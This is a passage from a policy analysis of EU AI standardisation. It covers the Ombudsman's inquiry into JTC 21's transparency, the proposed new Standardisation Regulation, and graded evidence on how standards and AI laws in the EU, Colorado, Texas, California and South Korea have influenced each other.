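The Ombudsman's inquiry examined whether the Commission was using these powers properly. It grew out of an exchange that began on 19 December 2024, when Corporate Europe Observatory, which was investigating JTC 21, sent the Commission questions. The Commission replied on 8 January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content that standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". The two sides met a week later. In May the group sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned, arguing that standard-setting must follow the rule of law, including transparency and rights to participate.

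Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It relied on both court rulings and made four demands:

- publication of the experts' affiliations
- public declarations by consultants of their interests and clients
- publication of minutes and working documents
- a better balance of interests in the committees

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed "difficult to reconcile with recent case law", since *James Elliott* requires it to monitor the standards bodies in detail. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its reviews of the drafts and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

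The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline she had set. It said that the complainant had quoted its earlier letter incompletely, and that it fully recognised its own central role before, during and after drafting. But it maintained that standardisation was a private activity and that CEN and CENELEC were mainly responsible for the drafting. It also objected that the complaint had left out the January meeting and the request for documents.

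By April the Ombudsman considered several points clearer, including how the Commission monitored the work and what it had done to include more people, but she was not satisfied about transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process. She called these issues significant because of the standards' legal status and their potential effect on fundamental rights.

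In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggested several ways to do so. When she announced the outcome two days later, the headline was about her request for more transparency rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

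The Commission can cite this decision as an independent finding that its controls are real, which counts against a simple version of premise 5, and the complainant can cite it to support its view that the process should be more open. But an ombudsman examines whether an institution has acted lawfully and followed good administrative practice, so she did not decide whether the legislature should have left "acceptable" to a committee. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her mandate, and her suggestions do not bind even the Commission. They also came six weeks after the Commission had cited EN 18286, too late to open up the drafting of the first standard.

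### The case against expert-group rules

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to treat JTC 21 much like its own expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. The Commission publishes the names of those groups' members, and members who serve in a personal capacity must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

The European Commission gave three reasons for refusing, besides the risk of losing industry's expertise. It said that expert groups, unlike standards committees, help to prepare legislation and policy, that standards bodies are private and can decide how to organise themselves, and that existing safeguards already ensure that finished standards comply with the law.

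An expert group gives advice that the Commission can ignore, while a standards committee writes a text that can give companies a presumption of conformity. That difference is at least as good a reason to require more openness from the committee as to require less, because its text has more legal effect. The private status of CEN and CENELEC is a better reason for caution, because the Commission cannot rewrite their internal rules. But EU law already requires them to consult particular interests, publish work programmes and report to the Commission, and lawmakers could add to those duties. The last reason holds only if nothing but the result matters. If two different limits on errors would both satisfy the law, an applicant still has an interest in knowing who argued for the higher one.

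A workable compromise would apply the disclosure rules but not the rules that exclude people. A Microsoft employee could stay on the committee but would have to publicly disclose her employer. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 moves toward this.

### The proposed new Standardisation Regulation

The revision was under way before the Ombudsman's inquiry began. The Commission finished evaluating the regulation in mid-2025 and consulted the public that autumn, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a March hearing by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society. The German occupational safety body KAN reported in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission completed its impact assessment at the end of May. The Commission published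 the proposal on 6 October 2026. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the open-technology think tank OpenForum Europe, lists the problems that led to the proposal, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, disputes over access to them, and slow adaptation to software.

The proposal goes further on openness than the Commission was willing to go in its reply to the Ombudsman. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by a Greek open-technology organisation, standards bodies would have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard. If the list gives only names and national bodies, it would not show that delegates from seven countries work for one company, or who a consultant's clients are.

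The proposal would also write the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment into legislation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law, and that European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part.

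Other parts of the proposal aim to speed up standard-setting, and some could make accountability harder. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes clearer deadlines, wider use of outside technical specifications, and interim documents that companies could use to show conformity before the full standard is finished. Giving a technical specification legal effect, for example, would help companies sooner, but the presumption of conformity would then rest on a text with less agreement behind it.

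The Commission could also send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI when the need is urgent or highly specialised. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes this because many important software standards come from organisations that EU law does not formally recognise. The IETF or IEEE might be candidates. An IETF group would publish its drafts and minutes, but its participants have no duty to represent countries or consumers, so the change could improve transparency while weakening representation.

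The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. That would still have been too slow for the AI Act, because four years from the first AI request in May 2023 would have ended in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. EN 18286, the first AI standard, took about three years and five months from request to citation, which was faster than the proposed average but still too late for the original date.

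The proposal treats common specifications as a fallback, but critics argue that they could create a parallel route within the standardisation system. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, which reports this criticism, wants them to remain a last resort in strictly defined cases and warns that the system could otherwise become more fragmented. A separate reform covers common specifications in several other product laws. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records that negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on it by late May. That reform does not amend the AI Act, which has its own rules on common specifications in Article 41. Kommerskollegium had advised coordinating the two reforms because adopting new rules on common specifications before the wider revision could create uncertainty.

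Small firms have mixed views of the proposed EU standardisation regulation. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards (SBS) and two other business groups welcome the prospect of technical specifications bringing a presumption of conformity sooner. But they fear that the proposal would limit EU-funded stakeholder groups to work on standards that support EU laws. That could exclude much of the work in SC 42, the source of some of the definitions and methods that reach Europe. They also warn that free access to standards will cost the standards bodies money, and they do not want the EU to cover that cost from the funds that pay for small firms' experts. On 3 December, the groups used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to repeat their call for stronger representation.

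Parliament and the Council must now examine the proposal and can change any of it. The current regulation was proposed in June 2011 and applied from January 2013, 19 months later. At the same pace, the new one would apply from about May 2028, five months after the AI Act's main high-risk duties begin. By then, JTC 21 would have written most of its first set of AI standards under the current rules on who may see the drafts.

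## What evidence there is that standards have influenced laws

People who argue over who should write harmonised standards, and people who credit ISO, IEC or IEEE with shaping AI legislation, assume that standards make a real difference to the law. Similar ideas are easy to find in laws and standards, but they do not show that one influenced the other, because the people who write them read the same research and some of them work on both.

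### Four kinds of influence

A standard has influenced a law if the law would have been different without it. No one can observe how the AI Act would have turned out without ISO, so the evidence has to come from dates, documents and wording. Standards, or a lack of them, can affect a law in four main ways.

| Kind of influence | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: a law borrows a standard's text | Distinctive phrases that appeared in the standard first, or a lawmaker's statement about the source | A shared source, such as an older law or an expert report |
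| Naming: a law names a standard or rewards its use | The text of the law, and companies, authorities or courts that then rely on it | Lawmakers copied another bill, or wanted to offer companies a defence and did not mind which standard it used |
| Timing: a law's dates depend on standards | Official reasons, and dates that move when standards are late | Late public authorities, lobbying or a change in political priorities |
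| Substitution: lawmakers turn to another body because standards are missing | A gap in standards when they decide, and an arrangement that ends when a standard arrives | A preference for a faster process, or for one that public officials control |

The evidence that a standard influenced a law is strong if documents show the link and other explanations are not fully sufficient. It is moderate if the link is likely but another explanation is also plausible. It is weak if there is little more than a resemblance between the standard and the law, or if a provision has had no practical effect.

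### Where the AI Act's requirements came from

In the memorandum accompanying its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk AI systems mainly from the ethics guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group. The Commission had appointed the group's 52 members from universities, companies and civil society in 2018, and more than 350 organisations had tried out the guidelines. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) also describes the Act as building on the group's work.

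The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements. Most of the technical requirements in the EU AI Act clearly correspond to one of them.

| AI Act | Expert group's guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | No separate requirement |
| Data and data governance (10) | Privacy and data governance, including the quality of data |
| Record keeping (12) | Traceability, as part of transparency |
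| Transparency (13) | Transparency |
| Human oversight (14) | Human agency and oversight |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and resilience to attack |
| Quality management (17) | No separate requirement |

SC 42 had little finished work on these subjects when the Commission published its proposal. SC 42's report on trustworthy AI was less than a year old, its vocabulary was more than a year from publication, and ISO/IEC 42001 was an early draft. Lawmakers later based their definition of an "AI system" mainly on the OECD's.

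IEEE has a better claim to indirect influence. Raja Chatila, who chaired the initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, and Virginia Dignum, who was also active in it, both sat on the expert group, so the two groups probably exchanged ideas. The guidelines mention ISO standards and the IEEE 7000 series as tools for putting the requirements into practice, not as sources for them. By 2019 dozens of companies and governments had also published principles with much the same values, so the group could easily have reached its list without IEEE.

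The guidelines do not explain Articles 9 and 17. The closest match for both is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a device's life, and Article 9 uses the same phrase for AI systems. Both laws require the manufacturer to reduce risks through design, control those that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Article 17's list of procedures and the medical device regulation's list both begin with "a strategy for regulatory compliance".

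The Commission almost certainly adapted these passages from the medical device regulation, and it is hard to say how much standards influenced them. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same sequence of design, protection and information. But EU medical device law already contained that sequence in 1993, seven years before ISO published the standard's first edition.

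The Act's definition of risk is a better example of borrowing from a standard. Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". ISO and IEC's guide for safety standards, Guide 51, has had the same wording since 1999, apart from the word "an". The medical device regulation adopted it in 2017, so lawmakers may have found it there, but the phrase came from ISO and IEC. The Act in effect follows ISO and IEC's approach to product safety, though the Commission later rejected ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for how organisations manage AI, partly because of its concept of risk.

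General similarities between the Act and AI standards are weaker evidence of influence than this phrase. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standards on management systems, risk and quality already contained many of the process duties that European AI standards need. A law that requires companies to plan, test, document and monitor will resemble those standards even if nobody copied anything.

### The Joint Research Centre's comparisons

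The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, compared standards with the Act several times between 2021 and 2024 to find out which standards could support it. The comparisons measured overlap, not whether the Act borrowed from the standards. The results are still indirect evidence about borrowing, because a law modelled on existing AI standards should fit them well.

*AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021) assessed 22 documents from ISO/IEC and the telecommunications body ETSI against eight requirements in the proposed Act. It divided each requirement into smaller parts, drew up keywords, and identified passages that dealt with each part. It then scored, from 0 to 1, how much each document would help someone put each requirement into practice. Only three of the documents were irrelevant.

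The draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had the highest overall score, 0.79. It received full marks for human oversight, for quality management, and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which Nativi and De Nigris treated as one requirement. But they left zeros out of the overall score, and the draft scored zero on record keeping. Including that zero lowers its average to 0.70. ISO/IEC 38507, which came second, scored zero on three requirements, and including those zeros lowers its average from 0.76 to 0.48.

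The study also found that none of the documents covered data management for AI systems that do not learn from data, or addressed whether children were likely to use a system. Some of the scores were provisional, since at least five of the documents were at one of ISO's earliest drafting stages.

Two years later, in the centre's *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) examined eight IEEE standards and sets of certification criteria, many of them still drafts. They recommended the draft of IEEE 7003 as a source on bias, partly because ISO/IEC's work on the subject was considerably less advanced. They thought IEEE 7001 could help with human oversight and with deciding what a system should log, but warned that its highest grades call for explanations that may be hard to produce in practice.

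Soler Garrido and colleagues also praised IEEE 7000 for being more prescriptive and more focused on products than the ISO/IEC documents. But it was not enough for the Act's risk management rules, because it covered too little of what happens after the design stage, such as monitoring a product once it is on sale, and did not prioritize the particular risks and values in the Act.

JTC 21 has since written its own drafts on bias, logging, transparency and oversight. It is unclear how much of their content came from IEEE. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that confidentiality rules still covered that content in early 2026.

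*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., May 2023) found that the international standards JTC 21 was considering partially covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. The Joint Research Centre's October 2024 briefing, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, was more critical, finding that international work tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals.

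| Requirement | Best score of any document in 2021 | Assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.83 | ISO/IEC work takes a very different approach to risk |
| Data | 0.5 | Standards must link data measures to the risks to people |
| Record keeping | 0.5 | Standards must set rules for choosing what to log and for testing the logs |
| Transparency | 1 | A planned ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation |
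| Human oversight | 1 | Standards must make providers test whether oversight works |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1 | ISO/IEC covers some techniques, but work on AI-specific attacks is mostly guidance |
| Quality management | 1 | ISO/IEC 42001 has some usable clauses but different objectives |

The 2021 study gave ISO/IEC 42001 full marks on quality management, but the 2024 briefing found it "not aligned in objectives and approach". The standard changed between draft and publication, and the Act changed too, but the difference in method probably matters more. The 2021 study looked for passages on the right subject, so a clause telling a company to assess risks would score well whether the risk was a lawsuit against the company or an applicant's unfair rejection. The 2024 briefing also considered whom the clause was meant to protect.

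This poor fit is evidence against lawmakers having modelled the high-risk requirements on SC 42's standards. They may still have borrowed smaller elements, such as the definition of risk.

### Laws that name standards

When a law names a standard, lawmakers clearly knew about it, but it is much harder to show that the reference changed what anyone did.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, is the best-known example. It required organisations that use high-risk AI systems to have a risk management policy and programme that was "reasonable considering" one of several benchmarks. It named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and also accepted any other recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements. The attorney general could designate others. The law also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied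 with such a framework.

An employer in Denver could therefore have used an ISO/IEC 42001 management system as evidence that its programme was reasonable. However, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the meaning of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Colorado's legislature had to define unlawful algorithmic discrimination itself.

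No company ever needed the clause, because legislators repealed Colorado's AI Act before it took effect. They had postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), lists the new duties. Developers must tell their customers about a system's limits and the kinds of data behind it. Organisations that use the system must notify people, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer a meaningful human review. The list does not include a risk management programme, the duty that referred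 to ISO/IEC 42001. This suggests that the revision removed both the duty and the reference, though a news summary could have left the duty out.

The new law's future is also uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold after Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April. The attorney general's office scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October.

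Texas's HB 149, a 2025 law that took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company also substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". ISO/IEC 42001 could qualify, but the law does not name it, so the clause is better evidence of NIST's influence than of ISO's. There may be little public record of how the clause is applied, because the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation and many disputes could end before a court considers whether a framework qualifies.

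California's SB 53, which has also applied since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require developers to follow one. A developer could comply by explaining why it finds most existing standards unsuitable. The frameworks are public, so anyone can check which standards a developer mentions.

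South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the government develop AI standards and recommend them to companies, and it supports voluntary certification. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001 or any other international AI standard, so any effect ISO has there will depend on which standards the government later adopts.

State legislators often adapt each other's bills, and a defence for companies that follow a recognised framework helps win business support. Both could explain why several laws contain similar clauses. Colorado's lawmakers may have wanted to give companies a familiar benchmark without having a strong view on ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

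The AI Act's presumption of conformity is a far more important reward for using standards than any of these references. But lawmakers took the rule from older EU product laws and put it in the Act before anyone had written the standards. Its inclusion shows their confidence in standardisation as a method, but is little evidence of the merits of any AI standard.

EU lawmakers extended that method in 2026. The regulation amending the AI Act requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the Act and other product laws together. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the machinery regulation. According to the amending regulation's recitals, machinery makers may still rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until AI standards for machinery are ready. A JTC 21 standard can therefore carry legal weight under a second law.

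### Did late standards postpone the AI Act?

The original timetable gave providers about 15 months between the deadline for the standards and the start of the first high-risk duties.

| Milestone | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21's standards finished | April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026; the other requested standards were still in development in October 2026 |
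| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed by 16 months to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products that other safety laws regulate | 2 August 2027 | Postponed by 12 months to 2 August 2028 |

Even the second deadline for the standards is unclear. The European Parliament's research service gives it as August 2025, but *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of Council of the EU slides about JTC 21's work that national officials received in September 2025, gives it as August 2026. Judged by the later date, EN 18286 was on time, but the rest of the standards were still late. The slides projected the first deliveries for the second half of 2026, by which time the high-risk duties would have started or been about to start.

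According to the slides, the delay came from technical complexity, the time needed for consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Even earlier in the process, the Joint Research Centre had noticed that participants were struggling to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover.

The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 is the most direct evidence that late standards affected the law. According to one recital, the regulation set new dates for high-risk duties because standards, common specifications and guidance arrived late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

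The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, tied the start of the duties more closely to standards. High-risk rules would apply only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Duties for hiring tools and other listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed this, and duties for AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the confirmation came late or never, the duties would have started by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

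If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that everything was ready, the rules would have applied to an employer's hiring tool from 1 July 2027. Further delays at JTC 21 would have pushed that date back, up to the December limit. This would have given anyone who wanted a later start a reason to slow the committee down. Parliament and the Council removed the mechanism but kept the final dates in the law they adopted, so the duties begin on those dates whether or not the standards are finished.

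Lawmakers write recitals to justify what they have decided, so recitals are not a complete account of their motives. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission publicly refused within days, but proposed a delay four months later. In those four months it had become clear that the standards would arrive too late, but political pressure had also grown. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules for a reason that did not depend on standards, which was that their drawbacks needed to be better understood first.

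The companies also wanted a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025, a few weeks after the code of practice for them appeared. If lobbying alone had been enough to cause a delay, both sets of duties should have been late. The main postponement affected the part of the Act that lacked its compliance tools, which suggests that the missing standards contributed to the delay.

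However, lawmakers postponed more than the missing standards required. The delay covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those of providers. Employers, for example, must tell workers before using such a system on them, which does not require a harmonised standard. The same regulation also weakened the duty to make staff competent in AI, which is unrelated to JTC 21's work. Both changes fit a wider effort to reduce the burden of regulation.

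National authorities were also late, which would have caused difficulties even if JTC 21 had met its deadline. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so lawmakers could have kept the date and told providers to find their own solutions. They delayed the high-risk rules instead, which is good evidence that they considered those rules hard to apply without standards. It does not show that late standards were the only cause of the delay, or that the delay had to be exactly 16 months.

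The postponement roughly restored the original plan for quality management, with almost 17 months between the adoption of EN 18286 and the first duties. A risk management standard adopted in June 2027 would leave providers less than six months before those duties begin.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations that ended in December 2023, seven months after the first request for standards. The duties in that chapter were to apply from August 2025, so a committee that started at once would have had less than two years to write a standard. The Act therefore provided for codes of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

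Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants. The process opened at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the Code a little over nine months later, on 10 July 2025, after the experts had missed their own deadline of 2 May. EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request to adoption. The Code was faster partly because its chairs could choose between conflicting comments without winning a vote of national bodies.

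The wording of the Act supports the view that the Code is a substitute for missing standards, but the Commission has not requested a standard for these models, which makes this less certain. Officials may prefer a document they can help to update as models change. Developers also release new versions of these models far more often than ISO or CEN publishes new editions of its standards.

Codes that substitute for standards have less legal force because following them brings no presumption of conformity. In the recitals to the 2026 regulation, European Union lawmakers cited this limited effect as a reason to remove the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act. Providers can still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate.

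The Code also depends on a standard in its copyright chapter, which commits developers that sign it to use web crawlers that follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309, published by the IETF in 2022. Later versions count only if the IETF shows that they are technically feasible and that AI developers and content providers, including rights holders, can implement them. For example, developers that have signed the chapter have promised not to crawl a newspaper's archive if the newspaper's robots.txt file excludes their crawlers from it.

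The engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, nearly 30 years before the IETF standardised it, and search engines followed it for decades in between. The Code would probably have included robots.txt even without a formal standard, but the IETF provided a precise text to cite, which matters in a dispute over whether a crawler read a file correctly.

The copyright chapter also covers other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that are widely used. If the IETF's AI Preferences group finishes its vocabulary, the Code could give it practical force without new legislation. Some of the group's participants feared this outcome, and their resistance helped to delay the vocabulary.

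The Code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, much like the safety policies that several AI companies had already published. No harmonised standard was available, so company practice had a large influence on the first detailed European rules for these models.

### How the law has changed standards

There is better evidence that laws have influenced standards. The Act determined which European standards JTC 21 would write and what each would cover. According to Nannini and colleagues, one draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14, and another covers accuracy and robustness from Article 15. In 2024 the committee started projects on quality management and conformity assessment to support the Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024)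 reported that the committee also refused to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context".

In quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 allow a rough comparison of what committees write without the law and with it. The two standards share many management techniques, so their difference in purpose is hard to explain without the Act.

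The law may also have influenced international work, though the evidence is weaker. Only two of the 22 documents in the 2021 study by Nativi and De Nigris scored above zero for record keeping. By early 2026, an ISO/IEC draft on AI system logging was among the texts supporting the Act's standards. The Act gave committees a strong reason to fill that gap, but engineers need good logs to investigate failures, whatever the law requires.

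Changes to the law can leave a standard out of date before anyone has to use it. Regulation 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal 12 days after CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. It allowed all small and medium-sized firms, not just the very smallest, to meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. It also moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, so JTC 21 has to check any draft that refers to the old provision. The Commission still cited EN 18286 in October, but a later edition may need to reflect the simpler option for small firms.

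### How strong the evidence is

Each grade below applies only to the claim in its row. A law can be strong evidence that lawmakers relied on a standard but weak evidence that the standard changed anyone's behaviour.

| Claim | Kind of influence | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42's standards supplied the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Wording | Weak | The Commission named the expert group as its source, and most of the standards were unfinished |
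| IEEE's ethics work influenced those requirements through the expert group | Wording | Weak | The groups shared members, but many other bodies had published similar principles |
| The Act's definition of risk came from ISO/IEC safety work | Wording | Moderate | The words are almost identical, but lawmakers may have taken them from medical device law |
| Colorado's 2024 law relied on ISO/IEC 42001 as a benchmark | Naming | Strong | The law named the standard |
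| That reference changed what companies in Colorado did | Naming | Weak | Legislators replaced the law before it applied |
| ISO or IEC influenced the Texas, California and South Korean laws | Naming | Weak | None of these laws names an ISO or IEC standard on AI |
| European standards affect how providers can comply with the AI Act | Naming | Strong | The Act grants a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has cited EN 18286 |
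| Late standards contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties | Timing | Strong | The recitals cite them, and duties that had their compliance tool began on time |
| Late standards were the main cause of the postponement | Timing | Moderate | Lobbying and late authorities also played a part, and the delay covers duties that need no standard |
| Lawmakers used a code for general-purpose models because standards were missing | Substitution | Moderate | The Act treats the code as a stopgap, but the Commission has not requested a standard |
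| The IETF's robots.txt standard shaped the Code of Practice | Naming | Strong | The Code cites RFC 9309, although the convention is much older |
| The AI Act changed the content of European AI standards | Law influencing standards | Strong | EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover similar ground for different purposes |
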